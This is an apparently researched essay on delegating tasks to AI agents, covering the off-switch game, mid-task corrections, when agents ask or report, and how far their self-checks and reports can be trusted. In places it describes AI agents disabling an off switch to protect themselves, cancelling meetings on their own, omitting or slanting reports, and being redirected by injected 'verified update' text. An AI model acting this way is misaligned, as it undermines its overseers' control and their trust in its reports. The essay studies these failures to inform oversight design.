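where E stands for the average over the contractor's beliefs. The first part is the value of proposing the action, and the second is the value of the better alternative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the client always chooses correctly. It is positive whenever the contractor thinks that the action might help and might also do harm. This holds even for a confident contractor, although the incentive shrinks. If the contractor is 99 percent sure that merging is right, waiting gains it only one dollar.

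The result no longer holds if the client makes enough mistakes. If the client gives the wrong answer with probability e in either case, proposing the merger is worth 40 − 60e dollars. This beats acting at once only if the client errs less than a third of the time. For the contractor that is 99 percent sure, the limit is about 2 percent. A completely certain contractor has no reason to tolerate any error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

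When the contractor's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive becomes

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|Pr(C).

Here π′(U) is how steeply the client's willingness to allow the action rises with the action's value, and Pr(C) is the probability that the client overrules the contractor's best guess. The first term is what the contractor gains from the client's judgement, which increases with the contractor's uncertainty. The second is what the contractor would lose if the client overruled it at random. A power cut has the same effect as a random overruling because it carries no information about the merger, so the contractor would have good reason to protect itself against one.

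The game also assumes that the contractor has no interests of its own. A contractor that wanted only a fee for every merger would gain nothing from the client's refusal. Asking is also free in the game. If each question delayed the migration at a cost of 5 dollars, the contractor that is 80 percent sure should still ask, but the one that is 99 percent sure should not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another weakness, that the contractor can learn only from the client's decision. A contractor that could learn the answer elsewhere might disable the switch, find out, and decide for itself.

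A designer can't solve these problems by making the contractor as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the contractor became less useful once it was more uncertain than the evidence justified, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off. A robot that is too certain, and knows the human is irrational, has less reason to defer, while one that is too uncertain asks too often to be efficient.

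These results describe agents designed to maximise the client's expected benefit. Today's contractors are language models trained to follow instructions rather than to calculate Δ, so how well they accept correction has to be tested by experiment.

### Steering language models during a task

People often intervene while these models work. In September 2026, OpenAI reported on agent tasks that its researchers had run over the previous six months and that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours. More than half of the successful ones had involved at least one intervention. An AI classifier judged success, and OpenAI counted only tasks with a clear outcome. A brief hint counts the same as a complete change of plan in this figure, and some of the tasks might have succeeded without help.

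Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, interrupted models partway through their written reasoning on mathematics and programming problems. They used open-weight models, whose reasoning they could pause and edit. They altered each problem so that its original answer was wrong, then supplied the correction between 10 and 90 percent of the way through the reasoning. Accuracy fell by up to 60 percent when the correction came late. In about 80 percent of the errors that followed a correction at the 30 percent point, the model had doubted the correction and kept working on the uncorrected problem.

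It helped to add a short passage, in the model's own voice, stating that the update came from the user and that the reasoning had to change. This removed the problem on the two easier sets of mathematics questions and reduced it on the harder ones. In most cases the corrected run also took less reasoning than starting again would have. However, a contractor should keep some doubt about corrections, because one that accepts any text labelled as a verified update can be redirected by anyone who can get text in front of it. The software should therefore check who sent the message before adding such a passage.

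Requests to hurry could also backfire. Wu and colleagues found that, on difficult problems, some models abandoned their reasoning almost at once when told to speed up, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percent. When the researchers cut off the reasoning altogether, models sometimes continued it inside the answer, which could then be ten times as long as normal. A client worried about a deadline might do better to reduce the task than to tell the contractor to work faster.

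These were single problems, and the model's work on them changed nothing in the outside world. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested agents that click through websites, where earlier actions have lasting effects. They adapted 165 tasks on shopping, mapping, coding and other sites. In each task, the first request was incomplete, wrong or too restrictive, and a message 60 percent of the way through corrected it. For comparison, the same agent also worked from the first request without receiving the message. The table gives the results for messages that added a missing requirement.

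| Model | Runs that succeeded without the message | Of these, failed with it | Runs that failed without the message | Of these, succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 | 1 | 143 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 4 | 143 | 55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 3 | 151 | 52 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 19 | 5 | 146 | 35 |
| Qwen3 | 14 | 2 | 151 | 32 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 14 | 5 | 151 | 27 |

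The best model, Opus, succeeded in 55 percent of tasks with the message, mostly within about ten actions of receiving it. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The study also doesn't measure how much the interruption itself reduced success, because it compares the interrupted agent with one that never got the information rather than one that had it from the start.

A correction can fail even when the agent acknowledges it. In one of the mapping tasks, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the journey started at a place called Randyland. In the unsuccessful run, the agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the form, so its answer was for the wrong journey. Similarly, the contractor in the migration could agree to store postcodes as text while the conversion program it started that morning went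 on storing them as numbers. The client should check a few new records as well as the reply.

Zou and colleagues say that interruptions rarely turn a success into a failure, since this happened in at most five of the 165 tasks for any model. But across the six models, only 105 runs would have succeeded without the interrupting message, and 20 of those (19 percent) failed once it arrived. Chance may account for some of these failures, since agents don't perform identically each time.

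Intervening can do more harm when the contractor usually does well. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) examines critics, models that watch an agent and step in when they predict it will fail. Their interventions consistently harmed agents that mostly succeeded, in some cases catastrophically, and modestly helped agents that mostly failed. The outcome depended more on how the agent reacted to correction than on how accurately the critic predicted failure.

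Simple arithmetic explains the pattern. Let f be the share of runs that would fail without intervention, r the share of those that an intervention rescues, and d the share of the other runs that it ruins. Intervening in every run changes the success rate by

fr − (1 − f)d.

In the table, the message rescued 271 of 885 failing runs, so r is about 0.31, and d is 0.19. At these rates, intervening would raise the success rate by 21 percentage points for a contractor that fails 80 percent of the time, but lower it by 9 points for one that fails 20 percent of the time. A good critic intervenes in fewer sound runs, but when the great majority of runs are sound, even a small share of false alarms can cancel the benefit.

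The paper therefore advises against intervening in the early steps and recommends running a small pilot to estimate r and d before using a critic. If the harm outweighs the benefit, it is better to let several attempts finish and choose the best. This advice is about how the contractor does the work. If the client's wishes have changed, or the contractor has misunderstood them, the work will be wrong without a correction, so the client has little to lose by sending one.

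### Taking the task back at set points

A client and contractor can also agree in advance when control will return to the client. *ScopeAct* (Zhang, 2026) tested this on smartphone tasks such as recording an expense. A large model, GPT-6.1 Sol, acts as the client and divides the task into subgoals, each with a condition for completion. A cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, acts as the contractor and chooses the taps and text entries from a prepared list.

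Luna moves from one subgoal to the next without consulting Sol. Sol regains control when Luna reports that it can't continue, when a monitoring program detects that the work has stalled, or when Luna has taken 12 actions on one subgoal. Sol can then revise the plan, supply a missing action, or end the task. When Luna has finished every subgoal, Sol checks the result against the original request and assigns more work if something is missing.

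Zhang ran 348 tasks, then repeated them with parts of the system removed. The success rates below are for a generous limit of 100 actions and half an hour per task.

| Version | Tasks completed | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 96.3% | $0.104 | 98 seconds |
| Sol chooses every action itself | 79.9% | $0.600 | 146 seconds |
| Task ends at the first interruption | 60.3% | $0.045 | 57 seconds |
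| No final check by Sol | 74.4% | $0.060 | 75 seconds |
| No automatic interruptions | 95.1% | $0.110 | 104 seconds |

Of these versions, success fell most when Sol could not help after an interruption, because 150 tasks ended at the first difficulty. But when Sol chose every action, the system cost nearly six times as much and completed fewer tasks. One developer ran these tests on his own system with short tasks, so the same division of labour may not suit a 40-hour migration.

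Removing the automatic interruptions, including the 12-action limit, lowered the success rate by only 1.2 points, or about four tasks, which could be chance. Luna itself had handed back control in 296 of the 414 interruptions, so the limit was mostly a backup. Zhang also replaced Luna with a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, which asked for help about 0.02 times per task, compared with 0.85 for Luna, and completed 89.9 percent of tasks. Zhang didn't test Qwen without the automatic interruptions, but a client would presumably depend on them much more with a contractor that so rarely asks for help.

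## When should the contractor report, ask or hand a decision back?

In Zhang's smartphone tests, the smaller Qwen model asked for help far less often than GPT-6 Luna. A contractor that rarely asks may be capable, or it may not notice when it needs help. To tell which, a client needs a standard for when a contractor should get in touch. Part of that standard follows from the agreement, and the rest depends on the burden of a message and the losses it might prevent.

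### The duty to inform

Joint intention theory describes what agents owe each other once they jointly commit to a goal. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) contrasts ordinary traffic, where drivers coordinate by following signs and rules, with a convoy, where they act as a group. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) shows how a convoy can fail if its drivers have only individual intentions. Driver A is leading driver B until B knows the way home. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he has no reason to go on leading and may speed away. Even considerate drivers can lose each other. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on.

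Levesque and colleagues first tried treating the pair as a single agent that keeps its goal until both partners believe it has been achieved or is impossible. This fails if one partner privately discovers that the goal is impossible, because that partner can no longer pursue it. The commitment also can't simply end when the partners' beliefs diverge, because any uncertainty about the other partner would then end the agreement.

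Their solution is for each partner to hold a "weak goal". A partner with a weak goal wants the job done or, after finding out that it is finished or impossible, wants both partners to know this. Later statements of the theory also cover jobs that have become irrelevant. The weak goal lasts until the partners mutually believe that the job is over, meaning that each believes it, believes that the other believes it, and so on. So a partner who discovers privately that the job is over can stop working on it but must tell the other.

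If the contractor in the migration learns that nobody can recover the password for the payments table, it may stop trying to copy the table, but it has to tell the client. Likewise, if the retailer gives up on the new database, the client has to tell the contractor. Levesque and colleagues add that a partner must be prepared to show that it has reached the goal, which they say is why contracts normally have concrete deliverables.

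They assume for simplicity that the partners can always reach mutual belief. This is hard over an unreliable connection, because any message may get lost, including each acknowledgement. But the requirement may be stricter than necessary. Friedenberg and Halpern (2023), in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, show that agents can act jointly without common belief in the usual sense, and that a variant tied to the agents' actions is, in a sense, enough. In the migration, the client mainly needs to have read a warning before doing anything that depends on it, such as writing to customers on Saturday. The contractor can ask for an acknowledgement and send the warning again if none arrives.

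The duty also applies only when the goal is achieved, impossible or irrelevant. It doesn't apply when a slow network makes the Friday deadline doubtful, or when the contractor can't tell which format the client wants. And a contractor that has crashed can't report the crash. The client can partly make up for this by agreeing on a time for each report and checking on the contractor if one is missing.

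### Weighing a message against its cost

*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) points out that joint intention theory doesn't set a policy for when to send messages. In an early system built by Nick Jennings, agents announced that they had achieved the goal as soon as they believed they had. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) presents STEAM, a set of general teamwork rules that also takes communication overhead into account.

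Tambe developed STEAM after programs that flew simulated military helicopters failed in unexpected ways. In one run, a scout crashed into a hillside and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its message. In another, a pilot program destroyed an enemy vehicle without telling the others, which then planned a needless detour around it. The programmers had written a coordination plan for each situation they foresaw, but failures kept occurring in situations they had missed.

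Let τ be the probability that the teammates don't already know some fact, M the cost of the resulting confusion, and C the cost of sending a message. An agent that stays silent expects the team to lose τM, and one that sends the message costs the team C. It should therefore send the message when

τM > C.

In good visibility, the pilots don't announce that they have reached a point on their route, because their teammates can see it and missing it would do little harm. They do report an enemy tank, even though the others have probably seen it too, because missing it would be so dangerous.

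The agent may also be unsure what a fact means. Let δ be the probability that an event really does put an end to the task, and N the nuisance cost of a false alarm. The agent should then announce the end of the task only if

δτM > C + (1 − δ)N.

Suppose the contractor hears that the old database may close for maintenance on Wednesday. It thinks there is a 30 percent chance that this makes Friday impossible and a 90 percent chance that the client hasn't heard. If the job is impossible and the client doesn't know, the client loses 100 dollars. A message costs 3 dollars, and a false alarm would lead the client to spend 50 dollars on a replacement. On average, announcing that the job is impossible would save 27 dollars but cost 38, so the contractor shouldn't do it. For such cases, STEAM has a weaker message that reports a threat to the task. This warning has no false-alarm cost, but its benefit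 is smaller. Even if it prevented only half the loss, it would save 13.50 dollars on average and cost 3, so it would be worth sending.

Tambe compared STEAM with a team that always communicated and one that rarely did. In a simulated attack under six sets of conditions, the STEAM team completed its mission every time, sending more messages in poor visibility and fewer when the penalty for sending them rose. The team that always communicated also succeeded, but it sent 10 to 20 times as many messages, and with more than six agents the simulation could no longer run in real time. The team that rarely communicated got stuck on the way to the battle position. In a different mission, transporting troops, a team that rarely communicated succeeded with one or two messages, fewer than the STEAM team sent, but it no longer performed properly when Tambe made the transport helicopters arrive late.

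This is evidence for weighing each message, though it comes from simulations by the system's own developer. The weighing was also rough, because STEAM used only low, medium and high values and took most of the costs from its programmers' knowledge of the domain.

### When to ask

A similar comparison shows when a contractor should ask a question. Let p be the probability that the contractor's own choice is right, L the cost of a wrong choice, and c the cost of asking, including the client's time. If the contractor acts on its own choice, it expects to lose (1 − p)L. If it asks and gets the right answer, the loss is only c. It should therefore ask when

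(1 − p)L > c,

or in other words when p is below 1 − c/L. With an error cost of 50 dollars and an asking cost of 3, the threshold is 94 percent. A contractor that is 90 percent sure expects to lose 5 dollars by acting, so it should ask. One that is 95 percent sure expects to lose only 2.50 dollars and should act.

This rule has the same form as the client's rule for approval gates, but here the contractor stops only when it is in doubt, so the result depends on how accurately it estimates its own reliability. If it claims to be 95 percent sure but is right only 85 percent of the time, it will act and lose 7.50 dollars on average, when asking would have cost 3 dollars.

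As in the off-switch game, the contractor has less reason to ask a client that makes mistakes. If the client's answers are wrong 5 percent of the time, the confidence below which the contractor should ask falls from 94 to 89 percent, so a contractor that is 90 percent sure should no longer ask.

Asking about a whole class of cases at once also helps. Suppose a question costs 3 dollars and a wrong guess about one ambiguous address would cost the retailer 50 cents. Asking about that address alone would never be worth the money. If 400 addresses have the same ambiguity, a wrong rule would cost 200 dollars, so the contractor should ask unless it is at least 98.5 percent sure of the rule.

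Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, adds doing nothing to the choice between asking and acting. His example, Microsoft's LookOut, reads a user's email and estimates the probability that the user wants to schedule a meeting. It can then do nothing, ask, or draft the appointment. The value of each option depends on whether the user wants to schedule a meeting, and LookOut picks the one with the highest expected value. It therefore does nothing when the probability is below one threshold, asks when it is between that threshold and a higher one, and acts when it is above the higher one.

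The contractor in the migration faces this choice if it finds duplicate records that the client hasn't mentioned. Suppose removing them is worth 20 dollars if the client wants them removed and costs 50 dollars if it doesn't, and asking costs 3 dollars. If q is the probability that the client wants them removed, the values are as follows.

| Option | Value if wanted | Value if unwanted | Expected value | Best when q is |
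|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | Below 15% |
| Ask first | 17 | −3 | 20q − 3 | Between 15% and 94% |
| Remove them | 20 | −50 | 70q − 50 | Above 94% |

The upper threshold is still 94 percent. The lower one keeps the contractor from asking about every improvement it can think of. If the client is busy and a question costs 10 dollars, the range for asking shrinks to between 50 and 80 percent. If a question costs more than about 14 dollars, the range disappears, and the contractor should either act or leave the duplicates alone.

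Horvitz also describes how the thresholds change with the user's situation. Unwanted action does more harm when the user is focused on something else, so the program needs more confidence before acting. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the threshold falls. Users of LookOut can set the two thresholds or the values assigned to the outcomes. A client could do the same for a contractor, for instance by telling it to ask whenever it is less than 94 percent sure about a change to the data.

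Sometimes the contractor can do less instead of asking. When LookOut can't work out the day of a meeting, it shows the relevant week and lets the user choose. In the migration, the contractor could mark suspected duplicates without removing any, so a mistake would do little harm. Horvitz explains the design and reports studies of when users like to receive help, but he doesn't measure whether people scheduled meetings better with LookOut.

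### How long to wait

Asking also takes time, because the client may not answer at once. Suppose that the contractor that is 90 percent sure has asked, and that an answer is worth 5 dollars to it. Replies arrive at a rate of 0.5 an hour, so the chance of a reply in any short period is half the period's length in hours. Waiting costs 0.5t dollars an hour after t hours, rising as the deadline gets closer.

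After t hours, waiting a little longer gains an average of 0.5 × 5 = 2.50 dollars an hour and costs 0.5t dollars an hour. The two are equal at t = 5. After that, the cost always exceeds the gain, because the cost keeps rising while the chance of a reply stays the same. The contractor should therefore wait up to five hours for a reply, then act on its own judgement. It will have received a reply by then about 92 percent of the time.

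Fewer questions are worth asking when waiting costs money. With this five-hour limit, the contractor gains an average of 4.59 dollars from an answer and loses 1.43 dollars by waiting for it. That leaves 3.16 dollars, barely more than the 3 dollars it costs to ask. The threshold for asking falls from 94 percent to just over 90 percent.

The result also depends on how the cost of waiting changes over time. If it stays at 2 dollars an hour, waiting always brings in more than it costs, so the contractor should wait however long the client takes. At a constant 3 dollars an hour, the contractor should not wait at all.

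A long silence may mean that the client is away. Suppose there is initially an even chance that nobody will answer. Each hour without a reply makes an answer less likely, so the expected benefit of waiting falls while the harm from delay grows. In this case, the contractor should stop waiting after a little more than an hour and a half.

A contractor should do other work while it waits for an answer. On Monday evening the contractor stopped for two hours while it waited for an answer about customer numbers. If it had set the affected records aside and copied others, the question would have caused no delay. A contractor should therefore look for doubtful points early, while it still has other work to do.

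### Passing a decision back and forth

A contractor may also hand a decision back. Falcone and Castelfranchi mention that a contractor may be less autonomous than the client expected because it lacks competence, conditions or knowledge. If it lacks only knowledge, asking a question may be enough. If it lacks a condition, such as permission to read a table, the client has to act. If it lacks the competence to judge whether two customers are the same person, it should leave that decision to someone else, since more information may not help.

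After handing over a decision, the contractor still has to plan for the possibility that nobody makes it. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how the researchers learned this from Electric Elves, an office assistant they built for their own group at the University of Southern California. Each user had an agent called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, volunteered its user for presentations and ordered lunch.

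In an early version, Friday learned from its user's past choices which decisions to make alone and which to hand over. When it handed one over, it waited indefinitely for a reply, and when none came, the other attendees sat waiting in the meeting room. The researchers then had Friday make the decision if the user didn't reply within five minutes. This worked better at first, but in daily use one user's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples. Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. A third delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, and a fourth volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give.

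A fixed time limit does not account for how serious a mistake would be. In the waiting example above, an answer worth 50 dollars instead of 5 would justify waiting ten times as long. Friday allowed five minutes whether it was about to move an informal chat or cancel a meeting with the director.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed rule with transfer-of-control strategies. Each strategy specifies in advance who may decide, for how long, and what happens if they don't. For example, under H(5)A the human has five minutes to decide before the decision returns to the agent. A strategy can also include a step that allows more time, such as postponing the meeting by 15 minutes. Friday could then ask, postpone the meeting, ask again and only then decide. In the migration, the contractor could ask about the customer numbers, move the affected records to the end of the queue, ask again, and choose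 a format itself if it still had no answer.

To compare strategies, the researchers estimated the quality of each party's decision, how soon the person would reply, how fast the harm from waiting would grow, and how much harm it would do to gain more time. Users took an average of five minutes to answer at their desks, an hour on a handheld device, and two days when the question was whether to give a presentation. The table shows the model's values for four strategies, where higher is better.

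| Situation | Agent decides at once | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user out of the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user in the office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large meeting, user out of the department | 14.6 | −200 quadrillion | 14.6 | 7.7 |

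The enormous losses come from assuming that the harm from waiting grows exponentially, so their size means little. Scerri and colleagues prove that when this harm doesn't accelerate and the chance of a reply stays constant, an agent that has handed over a decision should leave it with the person. The other columns are more informative. Asking and then deciding is worth nearly three times as much as deciding at once when the user is at her desk before a small meeting, but it gains nothing when she is out before a large one.

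The new version ran day and night from June to December 2000 for about ten users and monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were rescheduled, and the agents usually made at least half of those changes without being told to. None of the four kinds of serious mistake happened again. That is a good record, but the users worked in the group that built the system, and there was no objective measure of whether each decision was the best one. Some users began arriving a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and delayed the meeting.

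When the researchers varied the penalties in the model, Friday asked most often when the penalty for rescheduling a meeting was moderate. If the penalty is low, a mistake does little harm, so Friday decides alone. If it is very high, Friday can be confident that it shouldn't reschedule. A client therefore can't assume that a contractor with more at stake will ask more questions.

Users could also impose limits that overrode these calculations, such as forbidding Friday to move meetings to lunchtime or requiring it to ask in certain situations. In the migration, the client could require the contractor to ask before any deletion, however sure it is.

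### Whether language models ask

The calculations assume that the contractor notices when it is unsure, but a language model may not. It can fill a gap in the request with a plausible guess and carry on. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested this on office tasks with some of the information removed. Three models from 2025 each ran 100 sessions with a tool for asking the user.

| Model | Sessions with at least one question | Average point of the first question |
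|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – |

These differences between models with the same tool are large, but they don't show that GPT-5.2 was right to ask in 52 sessions, since a missing detail doesn't always matter. The tasks come from *LHAW* (2026), a method for removing information from long tasks in a controlled way. Some of the resulting gaps cause the task to fail, some lead to a valid result that the user didn't intend, and some are harmless. The right number of questions is therefore probably lower than the number of gaps, but a model that never asks has to guess even at the details that matter.

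The timing is easier to criticise. A contractor that first asked about postcodes 43 percent of the way through the migration would already have copied 17,200 records. Copying them again would cost 68.80 dollars, and the budget has only 40 to spare. A contractor could usually spot a missing format before starting work, although some doubts, like the one about customer numbers, arise only during the work.

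How much answers help a model finish is a separate question from how often it asks. Zhang's contractor completed far fewer tasks when it couldn't get help, and in the website tests by Zou and colleagues, many failing runs succeeded once users supplied a missing requirement. But those users did so without being asked. A contractor that has to find the gap and word the question itself would presumably gain less.

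Models can also ask too much. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models instructed to ask either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. *LHAW* measures the improvement in performance per question, so needless questions lower the score. Suppose one contractor asks 30 questions over 100 tasks and rescues 15 tasks, while another asks 300 and rescues 20. The second completes more tasks, but its gain per question is about 0.07 instead of 0.5. If a rescued task is worth $50 and a question costs $3, the first contractor's questions bring a net gain of $660 and the second's only $100.

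Li and colleagues train models with one reward for how to ask and another for when to ask. The first depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability that another, fixed model gives to the correct answer. "Can you tell me more about the database?" would get a small reward, because the reply would hardly change that probability. "Should I convert the old customer numbers or keep them?" would get a larger one. The second is a reward or penalty that depends on whether the request was ambiguous. Both need examples with known answers, so a contractor can't calculate them during a real job.

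A question is useful only if the client can answer it. A retailer's manager may not know which character encoding the old database uses, but she can say whether a customer's name looks right. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studies this problem in programming tasks where an agent questions a simulated user before it starts. It also examines which missing information affects success most.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes an agent that asks a specific question after a tool call fails for lack of information. This avoids many needless questions, because the failure shows that something is missing. Waiting for a failure would not have helped with the postcodes, though, because the database accepted them as numbers without an error.

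The contractor may also be able to find the answer itself. *AM-Bench* (2026) treats looking for information, asking the user and going ahead with an interpretation as separate choices. Each of its 48 tasks has one complete version and six in which goals, context or constraints are ambiguous or missing. The complete version is useful because any question about it is probably needless. *AM-Bench* also runs the models in different harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools, since the harness may also affect whether a contractor asks.

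### What a report should contain

What the client needs in a report depends mostly on what it will do next. In one of Tambe's simulations, a pilot program that sees an enemy tank sends a message with its own name, the flight plan to abandon, the reason, and the tank's position and direction. The other pilot programs need the position to avoid the tank, so STEAM adds it automatically. Telling them only to abandon the flight plan would have fulfilled the duty to inform but left them unable to avoid the tank.

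If the contractor has set the doubtful records aside instead of stopping the migration, a good Monday evening report might read as follows.

| Part | Report at 7 p.m. on Monday |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | "Should I convert customer numbers in the old format, or keep them as they are?" |
| By when | "By 10:30 p.m. on Tuesday. If I hear nothing, I'll convert them and keep the old numbers in a spare column." |
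| State | "10,000 of 40,000 records copied, 40 dollars spent, finish expected at 1 a.m. on Wednesday." |
| Evidence | "Row counts match for all ten batches. I compared 200 records field by field and found no differences. The comparison is attached." |
| Deviations | "2,400 of the remaining records use the old format, which the job description doesn't mention. I've set them aside and am copying the rest." |

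The decision comes first because a busy client may read no further. The question is specific enough for the client to answer in a word. The contractor based the deadline on the remaining work. The other 27,600 records will keep it busy until shortly after 10:30 on Tuesday evening, so an answer before then causes no delay.

If the contractor says what will happen without an answer, a client that agrees doesn't have to reply, and silence won't stop the work. But the contractor should propose such a default only for something the client can reverse, which is why it keeps the old numbers. If it wrote "If I hear nothing, I'll delete the old table", it would be treating an unread message as permission to do something the client can't undo.

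State and evidence belong in separate entries so the client can check the claimed state against the evidence. In the evidence entry, the contractor has to specify what it compared, since matching row counts would not reveal a damaged postcode. The client still has to decide how much to trust the evidence.

A contractor is most likely to leave deviations out of its report, because it considers them already dealt with. In Schmalbach's study, no agent listed remaining risks until it was given a template that included them. A client that wants deviations reported should therefore give them a fixed place in the report and have the contractor write "none" when there are none.

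## Can the contractor's reports and self-checks be believed?

A contractor that writes "none" under deviations may be wrong for three reasons. It may not have noticed the error. In the migration, it could check every batch, find that the row counts match, and never learn that the postcodes have lost their zeros. It may notice the error and leave it out, for example by reporting that it has moved all 40,000 customers when 300 addresses failed to convert. Or it may distort the report because it wants something the client doesn't. A contractor that earns a fee for cleaning up addresses has a reason to describe them as worse than they are.

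A contractor's report can be wrong because the contractor missed an error, left something out or slanted its account, and the remedies differ. A better self-check can catch a missed error but won't stop the contractor from slanting its report. Rewarding honesty can reduce omissions and slanting, but the contractor still can't disclose an error it hasn't found.

### Why a self-check misses what the work missed

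A contractor usually checks its work with the same beliefs it had when it did the work. Suppose it believes that postcodes are numbers and stores "02139" as 2139. If its check converts the original and stored postcodes to numbers before comparing them, they will match, and the record will pass however often the contractor runs the check.

Suppose half of a contractor's errors are slips, such as a skipped row, and half come from misunderstandings like this one. A self-check that finds 90 percent of the slips and none of the misunderstandings finds 45 percent of all errors. If each further run has the same chance of finding each remaining slip, a second run raises the total to 49.5 percent, and more runs can't raise it above 50 percent.

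Language models also tend to let an error stand when it is in their own output. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same wrong answers either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and tested 14 open models. On average, the models were 64.5 percent less likely to reach the right answer when the error was in their own reply. At that rate, a model that fixed 80 of 100 errors in the user's messages would fix only about 28 of the same errors in its own. Adding the word "Wait" after the wrong answer removed most of the gap. Tsui traces the gap to training examples that seldom contain corrections. Reasoning models are trained on examples with many more corrections, so their gap may be smaller. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) describes a similar effect in monitoring, where models rated their own earlier outputs more favourably than identical outputs attributed to another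 model.

The researchers planted the errors in these experiments. Tsui also collected errors that models had made on their own and left uncorrected. When the models saw these errors attributed to someone else, they caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. Models therefore seem to need more than a change of attribution to catch most of the errors they make on their own.

### Fresh sessions, tests and other checkers

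The easiest way to separate the check from the work is to have the same model review the result in a new session, without the conversation that produced it. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 items (code, documents and scripts), each with five planted errors. Reviews were scored by F1, which falls when a reviewer misses errors or raises false alarms. A review in a new session scored 28.6 percent, a single review with the full conversation history scored 27.1, and a second review in the same session scored 21.7.

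Review in a fresh session did clearly better than a second review in the same session, but its small lead over a single self-review could be due to chance. Song had claimed a clear lead over both, but withdrew part of that claim after failing to verify the records of one run. On average, each method found less than 30 percent of the planted errors, so a review that finds nothing is weak evidence that the work is sound.

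Having a different model review the work may help, depending on the model. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the best reviewer from another company scored 32.3 percent, compared with 28.6 percent for a fresh session of the original model, though this difference could be due to chance. A lightweight reviewer from another company scored 24.0 percent.

The benefit is clearer on problems with definite answers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of puzzles and questions. They define a checker's gain as the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the share of all answers that are right. If 60 percent of all answers are right and 75 percent of the accepted ones are, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were largest when the checker came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked itself. The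 strongest reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, perhaps because they had already checked them while solving the problem.

Models from different companies also make some of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third by chance. The overlap was larger among more accurate models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models acting as judges.

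A correlation of that size matters when a client relies on two checkers. If each misses 10 percent of errors and their misses are independent, 1 percent of errors get past both. With a correlation of 0.21, 2.9 percent do. The second checker is still useful, but a client that assumes independence underestimates the remaining errors by a factor of nearly three. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure how far the judges' mistakes overlap.

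A test can avoid the problem if it doesn't depend on a model's opinion. A survey of earlier research, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), concludes that self-correction works when reliable external feedback is available. In the migration, the client could supply a program that compares postcodes character by character. "02139" and "2139" would not match, whatever the contractor believed about postcodes. A test that the contractor writes may repeat its misunderstanding, so some tests should come from the client or a third agent.

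### Predicted and actual success

A contractor that asks for help only when its confidence falls below a threshold needs a realistic estimate of its chances of success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared estimated with actual success on 100 difficult programming tasks. One instance of a model did each task, and another instance of the same model estimated the first one's chance of success. The table gives the average estimates at three points during the work and after it.

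| Model | Actual success | Estimate at 25% of the steps | At 50% | At 75% | After the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

After the work, the estimates were 34 to 55 points too high. During the work, they fell by similar amounts in tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed, so a drop was not a useful warning. A client that halted every task whose estimate dropped below 50 percent would have stopped successful and failing tasks at similar rates.

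Kaddour and colleagues also told reviewers to look for bugs before estimating the probability of success. The share of failed tasks that received an estimate of at least 70 percent fell from 72 percent to 45 percent, while the cost of a review rose from 23 cents to 52 cents. For GPT-5.2-Codex, confidence fell equally for good and bad work, so the reviewer became no better at telling them apart. For the other two models, confidence fell more for bad work, although those differences could be due to chance.

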